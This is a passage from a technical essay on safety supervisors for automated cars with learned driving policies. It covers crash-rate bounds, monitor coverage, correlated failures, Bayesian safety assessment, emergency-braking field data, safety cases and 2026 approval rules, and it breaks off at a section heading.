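Using both kinds of supervisor is more convincing than choosing one. A capable supervisor can recognise trouble early and respond gently. A simple one brakes only for obstacles in the car's path that are almost within the car's stopping distance, so it should produce fewer false alarms. If either can trigger braking and neither can cancel braking triggered by the other, an error in the learned part cannot disable the simple one. In Synergistic Simplex, the learned model's lane estimate can replace full braking with releasing the throttle, which makes driving smoother but gives up some of that protection.

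This combination works best for stationary obstacles. At an intersection, the supervisor also has to predict where crossing cars will go, and the Aachen experiments showed that a simple prediction covering every possibility leaves the car waiting most of the time. The car would therefore have to rely mostly on the capable supervisor there. This makes the guarantee that Tram and colleagues proposed in 2018 hardest to obtain at intersections, the setting they proposed it for.

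To judge a company's supervisor, an outsider would need to know which sensors and model outputs each system uses, how far their training data overlap, which system controls the brakes in a dispute, how often the supervisor intervenes and whether it has any built-in delays. Waymo's posts describe a driving system that combines cameras, lidar and radar, and a validation layer that is the backstop when a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. They do not specify which sensors or model outputs the layer relies on, how often it intervenes or whether it has a built-in delay. NVIDIA's product page gives neither the sensors of its two systems nor the rule for disputes. Törngren and colleagues had already found in 2018 that the safety reports of General Motors and Waymo described duplicated systems but explained little about how the cars resolve conflicts between them. The details of Uber's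 one-second pause are public because accident investigators obtained the car's data and published their findings.

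## Calculating how much risk the supervisor removes

A supervised car can crash in two ways. Either the supervisor fails to prevent a crash that the policy alone would cause, or it intervenes needlessly and causes one, for example by braking in front of another car. Adding the two gives the crash rate per crossing:

r = d(1 − C) + (1 − d)·f·h.

Here d is the share of crossings that are demands, and C is the coverage. Among the remaining crossings, f is the share with a false intervention, and h is the probability that such an intervention ends in a crash. Because d is small, we can drop the factor (1 − d), which makes the result slightly too high and turns the equation into an upper bound:

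r ≤ d(1 − C) + f·h.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes similar quantities for judging a monitor: its safety benefit, the hazard that remains, and how much it reduces the system's performance. The remaining hazard corresponds roughly to d(1 − C). A needless stop that only delays the vehicle does not raise r, but it counts as a loss of performance.

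An error by the car becomes a demand only if it coincides with a dangerous situation. *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) models this coincidence. It takes the frequency and duration of hazards from recordings of German motorways, and its fitted curve gives an average duration of about 4 seconds. If the perception software fails while the road ahead is clear, usually nothing happens, so its permitted failure rate can be higher than the car's permitted crash rate. Fewer such errors are harmless at an intersection with traffic in every episode, like the one in the 2018 study.

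### Demands and overlaps

A supervisor's coverage is the share of would-be crashes it prevents. This differs from the share of overlaps that end without a crash, because many overlaps would end safely even if nobody intervened. Suppose the safety-critical areas overlap in 500 crossings, and 50 of these would end in a crash without a supervisor. If the supervisor prevents 40 of those crashes, its coverage is 80%, but 98% of the overlaps (490 of 500) end without a crash. An engineer who mistook the 98% for coverage would multiply the 50 would-be crashes by 2% and expect one crash instead of ten.

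A coverage figure calculated from the supervisor's own log leaves out every demand in which the sensors missed the other road user. The designer therefore has to count demands in the simulator, with the supervisor switched off. This is seldom possible on the road, because after a takeover nobody can observe what the policy would have done.

### An illustrative target

Suppose that 0.85% of crossings are demands, which is the collision rate from the 2018 study, and that the goal is at most one crash per million crossings. Both figures serve only as an illustration. If the supervisor never causes a crash itself, it may fail in a share of demands no larger than

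1 − C = 0.000001/0.0085,

or about 1 in 8,500. The required coverage is 99.988%.

To show with 95% confidence that the supervisor fails on at most 1 in 8,500 demands, a tester can expose it to demands and count its failures. If it fails on each demand with probability q, it has a (1 − q)ⁿ chance of handling n independent demands without a failure. This chance must be at most 5% when q is 1 in 8,500, which requires n ≈ 3/q, or about 25,500 demands. If the supervisor fails once during the test, the required number rises to about 40,300.

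The policy produces one demand in about 118 crossings, so collecting 25,500 demands takes about 3 million ordinary crossings. Testing the whole car directly against the goal of one crash per million crossings also takes 3 million. The two totals are always equal because the supervisor test needs 3d/r demands and each demand takes 1/d crossings on average, which gives 3/r crossings for any demand rate d and target crash rate r. With a better policy, the supervisor can be less reliable, but there are also fewer demands on which to test the supervisor.

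A simulator can shorten the test by skipping the uneventful crossings and starting each run just before a demand. This works only if the simulated demands match those the policy produces. Suppose the supervisor prevents 99.9% of crashes when the car is still short of the crossing lane, but only 60% when its front is already in the lane. If 95% of the simulated demands are of the first kind, the measured coverage is 97.9%. If the policy produces equal numbers of both, the true coverage is 80%.

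The calculation so far allots none of the permitted risk to crashes that the supervisor causes. Suppose half of that risk is allotted to them, and one false intervention in 500 ends in a crash, as in an earlier example. The supervisor may then intervene falsely in at most one crossing in 4,000. With the 4.9% false-alarm rate of the motorway monitor described earlier, it would cause about 98 crashes per million crossings.

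The value of h depends largely on who is driving behind. Red-light cameras are comparable because they make drivers stop suddenly at intersections. According to the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras* (2025), the cameras reduce dangerous side impacts but are associated with more rear-end crashes. Automatic emergency braking in the following cars reduces this side effect. The additional rear-end crashes are less severe than the side impacts, so a bound that counts every crash equally can penalize a cautious supervisor too heavily.

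### Why failure probabilities cannot simply be multiplied

The policy and the supervisor don't fail independently, because rain, dense traffic and hidden cars make a crossing harder for both. Multiplying the policy's failure rate by the supervisor's failure rate in a broad set of tests would therefore give the wrong rate for both failing together.

Let a be the probability that the policy fails in a particular kind of situation, and b the probability that the supervisor would fail there. Even if the two failures are independent within each kind of situation, the average over all situations is

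E[ab] = E[a]·E[b] + Cov(a, b).

The covariance is positive if situations that are hard for the policy tend to be hard for the supervisor too. The table gives an invented example in which a tenth of all crossings are hard.

| | Easy crossings (90%) | Hard crossings (10%) | All crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy would crash | 0.1% | 7.6% | 0.85% |
| Supervisor would fail | 0.1% | 5% | 0.59% |
| Both | 0.0001% | 0.38% | 0.038% |

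Multiplying the two averages gives 50 crashes per million crossings, but the true number is 381. The supervisor's average failure rate of 0.59% would imply a coverage of 99.4%. Its actual coverage is 95.5%, because nine in ten demands occur in hard crossings, where it fails more often.

The bound at the start of this section avoids the mistake, because coverage refers only to demands and so already includes the covariance. But coverage is hard to measure. Strigini points out in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* that engineers don't know which situations make each system fail, how much these situations overlap, or how often they occur in traffic. Software experiments have repeatedly found that separately written programs do not fail independently, so two programs that each fail once in 1,000 demands will generally fail together more than once in a million demands.

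### A supervisor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case where multiplication is valid. The work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it is fault-free. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and an engineer might reasonably argue that its design has no faults.

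Littlewood and Rushby call a system perfect if it will never fail, however long it operates. An assessor cannot be certain that a system is perfect, but can give a probability p that it is not. One way to understand p is as the share of systems that would contain a fault, among all those that comparable engineering methods might have produced for the same task.

Applied to a car, the proof runs as follows:

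1. A demand leads to a crash only if the supervisor fails. A perfect supervisor never does, so every such crash requires both a demand and an imperfect supervisor.
2. Assume pessimistically that an imperfect supervisor fails in every demand. The crash rate is then at most the probability that a crossing is a demand and the supervisor is imperfect.
3. Imperfection is a property of the design as a whole and does not vary from one crossing to the next. Once d and p are known, learning that a particular crossing is a demand reveals nothing further about whether the design has a fault.
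4. The two events are therefore independent, and the crash rate is at most d·p.

The second factor is the probability of imperfection, which is the probability that the supervisor has any fault that could ever make it fail. It is not the supervisor's failure rate. With d = 0.85%, a probability of 1 in 1,000 gives at most 8.5 crashes per million crossings. Meeting the target requires a probability of about 1 in 8,500. Littlewood and Rushby consider 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 plausible for a small system with machine-checked proofs and thorough testing. Even one failure in testing rules out the claim that the supervisor is perfect.

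The result is also an average over two different cases. If p is 1 in 1,000, the supervisor most probably never fails. But if it has a fault, every car with the same software has that fault, and in the worst case the whole fleet crashes as often as it would without a supervisor. An insurer might accept the average, but a regulator may care more about the case where the supervisor is faulty.

The proof leaves out anything that policy and supervisor share. For systems in which a monitor watches a working controller, Littlewood and Rushby add a term M for failures of shared parts, such as a common sensor:

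r ≤ M + d·p.

If shared failures cause one crash in 100,000 crossings, the car's crash rate is ten times the target even with an otherwise perfect supervisor. Shared failures also dominate the nuclear example, where the allowed probability is 1 in 100,000 for faults common to both protection systems and 1 in 1,000 for each system failing by itself. The probability that both systems fail is then 1.1 in 100,000, almost all of it from the common faults.

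False alarms need a separate calculation, with their own probability of imperfection and their own cost. A low demand rate does not reduce this risk, because a monitor can raise a false alarm at any time. A monitor whose false alarms are dangerous may need a probability of imperfection as low as one in a million, unless tests show that even a faulty monitor would seldom raise a false alarm.

### Whether a supervisor that depends on perception could be perfect

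In May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had treated real roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset, which blanked the displays. Littlewood and Rushby note that the monitor had done what its designers specified, but high roll rates were a poor sign of faulty data.

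They conclude that perfection is the wrong concept for a condition meant to represent the outside world. Such a condition matches reality with some frequency, which engineers have to measure. Strigini allows that a simple monitor may never miss a hazard of the kind it was built for, but considers this less likely in more complex environments. Designers make errors and also accept some missed hazards to avoid false alarms.

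An overlap supervisor contains parts of both kinds. A proof can cover every possible input to the rectangle test, but it can't show that the rectangles match the cars' real positions. Popov and colleagues cite detection rates of 80% to 99% per object for good learned perception systems. A system that misses an object in one image may find it in the next, so these rates don't give the chance that it overlooks a car for a whole approach. If the supervisor overlooked the other car in 1% of demands, there would be 85 crashes per million crossings.

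The lidar detector of Bansal and colleagues is closer to perfect, but its proof holds only under conditions such as clear air. A supervisor that depends on perception could therefore be perfect only under stated conditions, and M has to include the measured rate at which those conditions fail on the road. For an intersection, M is probably the largest part of the sum, so the product rule removes the easier part of the problem.

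### When a better policy makes the supervisor less effective

Coverage also changes when the policy learns. The supervisor in the earlier example prevents 99.9% of crashes when the car is short of the lane and 60% when it is already in it. Out of 1,000 demands, 950 are of the first kind and 50 of the second, and about 21 end in a crash. If retraining removes nine tenths of the first kind and none of the second, demands fall by 86% but crashes fall by only 4%, because coverage drops from 97.9% to 86.1%. If retraining also doubled the second kind, demands would still fall by about 80%, but crashes would nearly double.

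Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether this happens in practice. They were responding to a common plan for assessing automated cars, which they call "illusory". The plan is to measure the supervisor's coverage once, measure each new version of the policy alone, and multiply the two results.

The driving policy was trained by reinforcement learning in the CARLA simulator and saved at five stages of training. It had no separate modules for perception and planning. The supervisor used simulated lidar and a non-learned algorithm that tracked obstacles over two successive measurements and braked when the distance to an obstacle became too short for the relative speed.

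Each version drove 2,400 trips. The trips combined 150 starting points, four random variations and four levels of traffic, from 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles up to twice as many of both. A trip ended at a crash or at its destination. The experiment then had three steps:

1. The policy drove every trip without the supervisor, while the program recorded all its actions.
2. The program replayed the same actions with the supervisor watching. It logged the supervisor's alerts but did not let it brake.
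3. In trips that had ended in a crash, the program enabled braking for the last 2 seconds. If the car avoided the crash, the supervisor had succeeded.

The replay tests the supervisor on every crash that the policy would have caused. If the group had instead repeated the trips with the supervisor on, an early false alarm could have slowed the car and prevented the dangerous situation. The 2 seconds give the car enough room to stop from its top speed of 50 km/h. At that speed it covers 28 m in 2 seconds, and it needs 19 m to stop, assuming a half-second reaction delay and braking at 8 m/s². Most of the supervisor's failures therefore probably had some cause other than a lack of room, such as an obstacle that it detected late or not at all.

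The table shows crashes per 100 km without and with the supervisor, and the coverage.

| Traffic | Measure | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Without supervisor | 95 | 50 | 66 | 54 | 29 |
| | Coverage | 76% | 76% | 69% | 72% | 57% |
| | With supervisor | 22.8 | 12.0 | 20.5 | 15.1 | 12.5 |
| Twice the pedestrians | Without supervisor | 95 | 48 | 68 | 64 | 32 |
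| | Coverage | 73% | 73% | 70% | 66% | 54% |
| | With supervisor | 25.7 | 13.0 | 20.4 | 21.8 | 14.7 |
| Twice the vehicles | Without supervisor | 96 | 69 | 76 | 79 | 51 |
| | Coverage | 71% | 75% | 71% | 73% | 60% |
| | With supervisor | 27.8 | 17.3 | 22.0 | 21.3 | 20.4 |
| Twice both | Without supervisor | 97 | 74 | 79 | 80 | 55 |
| | Coverage | 73% | 74% | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| | With supervisor | 26.2 | 19.2 | 23.7 | 24.0 | 22.0 |

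The supervisor made every version of the policy safer. The stage 5 policy was the safest by itself, but it was less safe than the stage 2 policy once both had the supervisor. The contrast was greatest with twice as many vehicles, when stage 5 crashed 26% less often than stage 2 if neither had the supervisor and 18% more often if both did. By stage 5, the policy had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the supervisor could prevent, so the supervisor could prevent a smaller share of those that remained.

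An assessor who applied the coverage measured at stage 2 to stage 5 would have predicted 10.7 crashes per 100 km, averaged over the traffic levels. The actual figure was 17.4, so the prediction would have been 39% too low.

Each cell is based on at most 600 trips, so the difference between 12.0 and 12.5 crashes in normal traffic could be chance. The drop in coverage is too large to be chance, and the supervised car got worse from stage 2 to stage 5 at all four traffic levels. False alerts occurred in 0.4% to 1% of simulation steps. At ten steps per second, 0.5% is one false alert every 20 seconds, which is far too often for a real car.

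Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. Their policy was immature and, even at its best, crashed about every 2 to 3 km. They trained it only once, and the set-up did not allow the supervisor to cause crashes. No later study seems to have repeated the experiment with a mature policy or with several training runs. But the mechanism does not depend on the policy being immature. A mature policy may show it more strongly, because its few remaining failures are likely to be unusual.

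They also ask whether using the supervisor's alerts in training would make the loss of coverage worse. The penalties on interventions described earlier seem likely to have this effect. d and C have to come from the same version of the policy, so every retraining requires a new test of the policy and supervisor together.

### Adding what is known before the test

The classical test requires 3 million crossings for a carefully verified car and a hastily built prototype alike. Bayesian methods combine the test results with earlier evidence. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown crash rate, and updates it with the results. Classical confidence of 95% means that a car worse than the target would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test, whereas Bayesian confidence of 95% means there is a 95% probability that the car meets the target, given the prior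 and the results.

When a test produces no crashes, the conclusion depends heavily on the assessor's choice of prior distribution, and people often choose one for mathematical convenience. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which requires the assessor to state only a probability θ that the crash rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε. The method then finds the least favourable of all the priors that agree with this statement.

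For a test without crashes, the worst case is easy to find. It places the probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above the target p, where a bad car is hardest to tell from a good one. After n crossings without a crash, the confidence that the rate is at most p is

θe^(−nε) / [θe^(−nε) + (1 − θ)e^(−np)].

Suppose the target is one crash per million crossings and the goal is one per 100 million. With 90% prior confidence that the goal is met, reaching 95% confidence that the target is met takes about 755,000 crossings, a quarter of the number the classical test requires. With 10% prior confidence, it takes 5.2 million, more than the classical test requires. The two methods require the same number of crossings when the prior confidence is about 50%.

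Prior confidence in an automated car's safety also reduces the miles needed to show that it causes no more deaths per mile than the average US driver. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate that the classical method requires 275 million miles without a death. With 90% prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than the average driver, 69 million are enough.

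Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior confidence could come from simulation and from a verified safety subsystem. An assessor could look at similar subsystems with similar proofs and count how many turned out to be free of faults after long use. The supervisor would then also serve as evidence about the car before it has driven far. But in the intersection example, the ambitious goal requires the supervisor to fail in no more than 1 of 850,000 demands. It is hard to justify 90% confidence in such a figure for a supervisor that depends on perception. Strigini concedes that the strong prior claims that would make the method most useful are not yet commonly believable.

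Retraining also complicates this calculation, because a new version of the policy changes which failures the supervisor has to handle. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat a constant crash rate as a first approximation. They extend the method to pairs of versions, so that an assessor who is fairly sure that an update is an improvement can keep part of the earlier evidence. The Terrosi experiment shows why the assessor must be fairly sure that the supervised car has improved, and not just the policy.

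Bishop and colleagues avoid the extreme target by estimating the car's chance of getting through a limited period of future driving without a crash. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that crashes are negligibly rare. In the worst case, the assessor assigns the other 10% to a crash rate low enough for the car to survive the test but high enough to cause a crash later. After any number of crossings without a crash, the car has at least a 97% chance of getting through the same number again, and about a 94% chance of getting through five times as many. This is a much weaker claim than one crash per million, but a company can support it before driving millions of crossings.

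### Emergency braking in ordinary cars

Automatic emergency braking is the only supervisor of this kind with a long record on public roads. The largest study is *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) by PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the US government. It combines equipment data for 98 million cars with police reports from 16 states.

Nobody knows how far each of these cars drove, so PARTS compares two kinds of crash. It counts how often cars with and without the system hit the car in front, and how often someone hit them from behind, which should depend on how much they drive but not on their own brakes. The effectiveness is

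1 − (S₁/K₁)/(S₀/K₀),

where S is the number of cars that struck the one ahead, K the number struck from behind, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for cars with and without the system. If unequipped cars strike as often as they are struck, and equipped cars strike 51 times for every 100 times they are struck, the effectiveness is 49%.

| Crashes | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
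| Front-to-rear, all | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% |
| Front-to-rear, moderate injury or worse | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% |
| Front-to-rear, serious injury or death | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% |
| Pedestrians, cyclists and similar, any injury | 8.5% | 3.6–13.2% |
| Pedestrians, cyclists and similar, serious injury or death | 10.0% | 1.5–17.8% |

The reduction in front-to-rear crashes rose from 45.5% for cars from model years 2015–2017 to 51.6% for those from 2021–2023. It was smaller in bad weather.

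Estimates for pedestrians vary more. Keall and Newstead (2026), in *Analysis of real word safety benefits of pedestrian autonomous emergency braking*, found 17% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians or cyclists in Australia and New Zealand (confidence interval 5% to 27%). Emergency braking without pedestrian detection brought no reduction. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall but no difference at night on roads without streetlights, whereas Keall and Newstead estimated a larger benefit at night. The IIHS result illustrates how much coverage depends on the mix of demands, since the same systems would prevent a much larger share of pedestrian crashes in a well-lit city than on unlit country roads.

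The estimated reduction in risk also depends on which crashes are counted. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) describes an insurance study in which cars with emergency braking alone had 13% fewer property damage claims. Such claims also come from crashes that emergency braking cannot prevent, so the 13% figure is compatible with the system halving the crashes it was designed to prevent.

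None of these figures strictly measures coverage. PARTS records whether a car was built with the system, not whether the driver had switched it off. It also cannot separate injury crashes that the system prevented from those it only made milder. Its method detects almost none of the crashes that the system causes, because a car that brakes needlessly and is hit from behind is counted in the comparison group. If needless braking made equipped cars 2% more likely to be hit, the true reduction would be 48.1% instead of 49.1%, and the extra crashes would not appear in the result. The studies therefore provide some evidence about C but almost none about f·h.

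The drivers in these studies were people. A person looking at a phone may run into a slow car straight ahead, a crash that radar and an emergency brake can easily prevent. A learned policy monitors the road all the time and would probably avoid that crash, so the situations in which it needs the supervisor may be harder to handle. But an automated car can carry better sensors and a supervisor that also monitors traffic from the side. Bishop and colleagues state that, in general, nobody can estimate a monitor's effectiveness separately from the vehicle it monitors. If a supervisor did no better than the 49.1% for front-to-rear crashes, the policy in the intersection example would still crash about 4,300 times per million crossings.

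## Evidence for approving a supervisor and watching it in service

An assessor cannot approve a supervisor on a calculated crash rate alone, because each number in the calculation comes from a test or an assumption that may not fit the car in question. A safety case sets out these dependencies in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, recommend that the case for an automated vehicle explain what the system is, where it will operate, how much trust it needs, whether it deserves that trust at launch, and whether it will still deserve it after its surroundings change.

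### A safety case in five claims

The top claim might be that the supervised car crashes at most once per million crossings in a named city, on dry or wet roads, at up to 10 m/s. The five premises behind the 2018 remark become the supporting claims.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Finding that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| The area is large enough | Braking tests on the worst permitted surfaces | A stopping distance longer than the area |
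| The supervisor detects the overlap | Drives with independently measured positions; injected sensor faults | A road user inside the area, with no overlap reported and no warning that detection is impaired |
| The takeover comes in time | Measured delay from overlap to braking; proof of the switching logic | A delay longer than the area allows for, or a state in which the policy can block the takeover |
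| The fallback manoeuvre works | Replayed demands from the current policy | More crashes than the target allows, or one type of demand that regularly ends in a crash |
| Policy and supervisor do not fail together | Faults injected into shared parts; counts of road users that both missed | A shared input that disables both when it is wrong |

A manufacturer can often fix a disproved claim by narrowing the conditions it covers. Suppose the safety-critical area reaches 17.5 m ahead, which is enough for the car to stop from 10 m/s on a wet road. A test then shows that the car brakes at only 2 m/s² on packed snow, so it needs 30 m to stop. The claim still holds if the car avoids snow or drives on it at no more than 7.4 m/s, but the assessor now also needs evidence that the car recognises snow.

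Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose writing such conditions as contracts, which state what a component's output should satisfy and under which assumptions. When an assumption fails, the component should report an unknown or degraded state. For example, if haze cuts a lidar's range to 10 m, the supervisor should report this and limit the car's speed. A supervisor that keeps reporting a clear road fails the test, even if the road is clear.

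### What the tests have to measure

Braking tests should combine adverse conditions that can occur together. A descent adds more to the stopping distance on a wet road than on a dry one, so separate tests on a flat wet road and a dry hill would not capture the full increase.

Testers have to measure the delay from when the real areas overlap, not from when the software reports the overlap, so they need an independent record of both vehicles' positions, for example from precise satellite positioning. Suppose sensor processing takes 0.15 s, the overlap check 0.04 s, and the switch and the signal to the brakes 0.05 s, and half of the brakes' build-up time adds 0.2 s. The total delay is 0.44 s, but measuring from the software's report would give only 0.25 s.

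The longest delay matters more than the average, so testers should measure it with the car's computers under full load. If a design allows for 0.5 s and the delay reaches 0.54 s, a car travelling at 10 m/s on a dry road overruns its safety-critical area by 0.4 m and hits a stationary obstacle at the edge of that area at 2.5 m/s.

The switching logic is usually small enough for a proof. Four operating modes and six yes-or-no inputs, for example, give 256 combinations, and a program called a model checker can check them all. The check should establish that every reported overlap leads to a brake command within one cycle, that the policy cannot cancel this command, that control returns to the policy only after the areas have separated, and that the car stops if the supervisor's live signal disappears.

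Such a proof shows only that the logic matches its specification. Uber had deliberately built in the one-second pause that preceded emergency braking in Tempe, so a proof against Uber's own specification would not have exposed the pause as a fault. The assessor has to review the specification as well.

In fault injection, testers deliberately corrupt data, for example by freezing a camera image, shifting a position by a metre or deleting a pedestrian. Deleting the pedestrian from the policy's input only tests whether the supervisor makes up for the policy's error, while deleting her from data that both systems use tests a common cause of failure. Testers can move the deletion upstream one processing step at a time to find the point where a single error first disables both systems. The rate of failures at or upstream of that point belongs in the risk calculation's term for shared failures.

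Bloomfield and colleagues recommend using experiments, where possible, to estimate how strongly the two systems' failures are correlated. Selva Kumar (2024), in *Continuous Improvement of Driving Automation*, compared two driving programs in the CARLA simulator and documented a scene in which both missed a bicycle. Checking one program against the other cannot reveal such a miss, so the test needs the true positions of the objects in the scene.

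Replaying demands in simulation, as Terrosi and colleagues did, tests the fallback manoeuvre. The value of these tests depends on the simulator's accuracy. Bloomfield and colleagues want manufacturers to justify the role of each simulation and to show that the simulated behaviour can be trusted. An assessor can check the simulator by repeating a sample of the demands on a test track with dummies. If the real car needs a metre more to stop than the simulated one, the assessor should not count as successes any simulated cases in which the car stopped with less than a metre to spare.

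### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262 is the main standard for hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electronics. It ranks safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest, according to how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how well people could control it. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough.

A designer may split a level D requirement between two redundant parts. Either both parts meet level B, or one meets level D and the other needs only quality management. The second split suits a learned policy because only the supervisor then has to meet level D. Each part must still fulfil the requirement by itself, and the designer must show that the two are sufficiently independent. If the policy and supervisor share perception software, that software must also meet level D.

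The split helps only with the requirement to avoid collisions. The supervisor alone has to meet the separate requirement not to brake without cause, because it can override the policy.

A supervisor that works as designed but does not recognise a pedestrian in a dark coat has no fault in the sense of ISO 26262. ISO 21448 covers hazards like this, which come from the limits of a design or from foreseeable misuse. The manufacturer has to search for conditions that trigger these failures, such as low sun on a wet road, reduce the risk from those it finds, and argue that the risk from undiscovered ones is acceptably low. It also chooses and justifies the criterion for "acceptably low".

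UL 4600 covers the safety case as a whole. It lists the topics the case must address and calls for independent assessment and safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show when a claim in the safety case no longer holds. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. As a technical specification, it has less standing than a full ISO standard.

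None of the four documents prescribes a coverage, a maximum rate of false interventions or a size for the safety-critical area. A certificate of compliance with ISO 26262 is therefore weak evidence that the supervisor will detect an overlap in fog.

### Approval rules in late 2026

The United Nations has prepared two related texts on automated driving. Global Technical Regulation 26, which the forum adopted in June 2026, is for countries that write such rules into their own law. UN Regulation 185, still a draft, is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise each other's approvals. According to a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), the draft counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the member countries object, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027.

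According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and reports from service than on tests with fixed pass marks. The draft technical regulation required that the driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision" and that the system try to make unavoidable collisions less severe. According to the law firm Sidley's analysis, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft contained no quantitative performance requirements. It is therefore up to the manufacturer to argue, and the authority to judge, whether a coverage of 80% is enough.

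GlobalAutoRegs lists amendments, proposed shortly before the vote, that would require manufacturers to describe how the system responds to failures, including its fallback, redundancy and the diversity of its parts, and to document the limits of each simulation tool. The car would also have to record images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after. That is long enough to show the approach to most overlaps, but an assessor would also need the policy's intended action and the supervisor's list of obstacles.

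Several gaps remain. In papers from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Britain lists requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching provision for assessment. Japan wants to examine whether end-to-end systems need their own rules, since their decisions are hard to reproduce and their accidents are hard to trace to a cause. In another paper, Britain considers approving a driving system separately from the vehicle. This would spare a supplier repeated audits, but the supplier might withhold information from the carmaker. That could be serious for a bought-in supervisor, because the carmaker has to know which inputs the supervisor shares with the policy.

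The closest legal counterpart to a safety-critical area is the "safety distance" in an EU rule for automated parking. The EU has allowed driverless vehicles since 2022, but its small-series scheme caps registrations at 1,500 per vehicle type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifts this limit for cars that park themselves. The manufacturer must declare the safety distance at which the car reacts to an object, a maximum speed of no more than 30 km/h, and the smallest road user the car can detect.

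An assessor can check whether these values are consistent. With a half-second delay and braking at 8 m/s², 3 m ahead is enough to stop from speeds up to 4 m/s (about 14 km/h), while stopping from 30 km/h takes 8.5 m. The regulation's tests place the smallest object behind a curve, on a ramp and just beyond a ramp, and move objects into the car's path from hidden positions. The car must avoid every collision in its direction of travel, which is stricter than the general wording of the UN text but feasible at low speed.

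The United States has no federal approval process for such systems, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles. On 31 July 2026, NHTSA opened a consultation on new voluntary guidance, with proposed topics including safety cases, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. Comments are due a year later. NHTSA has also asked to renew its incident reporting requirements for three years in a streamlined form. An intervention that prevents a crash produces no crash report, so these data cannot be used to measure how often a supervisor was needed.

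Two bills would require safety cases. The SELF DRIVE Act would require manufacturers to show theirs to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. That bill passed a House subcommittee 12 to 11 in February 2026. The BUILD America 250 Act would cover heavy and other commercial vehicles but not most robotaxis, according to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*. Both bills were still before Congress when Holland & Knight (2026) reviewed them in June.

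China helped lead the work on the technical regulation, according to Internet Info Agency's *UN Adopts First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Like the United States, China belongs to the agreement behind that regulation but not to the one behind Regulation 185, so the new requirements bind manufacturers in China only through Chinese rules.

### What to measure on the road

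Since the rules set no thresholds for a supervisor, an assessor can make regular reporting of the following counts a condition of approval:

- **Overlaps:** analysts should count these afterwards from the full sensor recordings and not from the supervisor's own log.
- **Interventions:** all takeovers, with their trigger and duration.
- **False interventions:** analysts can only estimate these, by replaying the scene with the policy in control and varying how the other drivers behave.
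- **Late takeovers:** cases in which braking began later than the area allows for, even if nothing happened.

Intervention rates per 1,000 km are easy to compare but depend on the route. A fleet that moves half its driving from city streets to motorways will roughly halve its interventions at intersections per kilometre without any improvement. Measuring interventions per 1,000 crossings with conflicting traffic avoids this problem.

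Evidence from crashes supports counting overlaps. A European Commission paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs tested several warning measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When one crash and one stretch of normal driving were picked at random, the distance to the vehicle ahead identified the more dangerous one 88% of the time, and the time to collision 83% of the time. But thresholds are hard to set. The indicators Selva Kumar built on the principles of UL 4600 recognised hazards such as tailgating but also produced false alarms and misses.

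Guerin and colleagues offer a way to combine such counts. Let S be the average safety score of a drive and P its average progress. Their three measures are

safety gain = S(with monitor) − S(without),

residual hazard = S(reference) − S(with monitor),

availability cost = P(without) − P(with monitor).

In 10,000 crossings with 85 demands, a supervisor with 80% coverage prevents 68 crashes. If it also intervenes falsely in 4.9% of the harmless crossings, it makes 486 false interventions. If one in 500 of these causes a crash, the supervisor causes about one crash. The safety gain is then 67 crashes, and the residual hazard is 18, which is the 17 crashes it fails to prevent plus the one it causes. If each false intervention adds a six-second delay, the loss of availability is about 0.3 seconds per crossing.

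For a driving supervisor, the reference should be a crossing without a crash. Guerin and colleagues designed the measures for perception monitors and assume that the car drives optimally whenever its perception is correct. But the 2018 policy collided even though it had exact positions. If the reference were that policy with perfect perception, its own bad decisions would not count as a hazard.

### When fewer interventions are bad news

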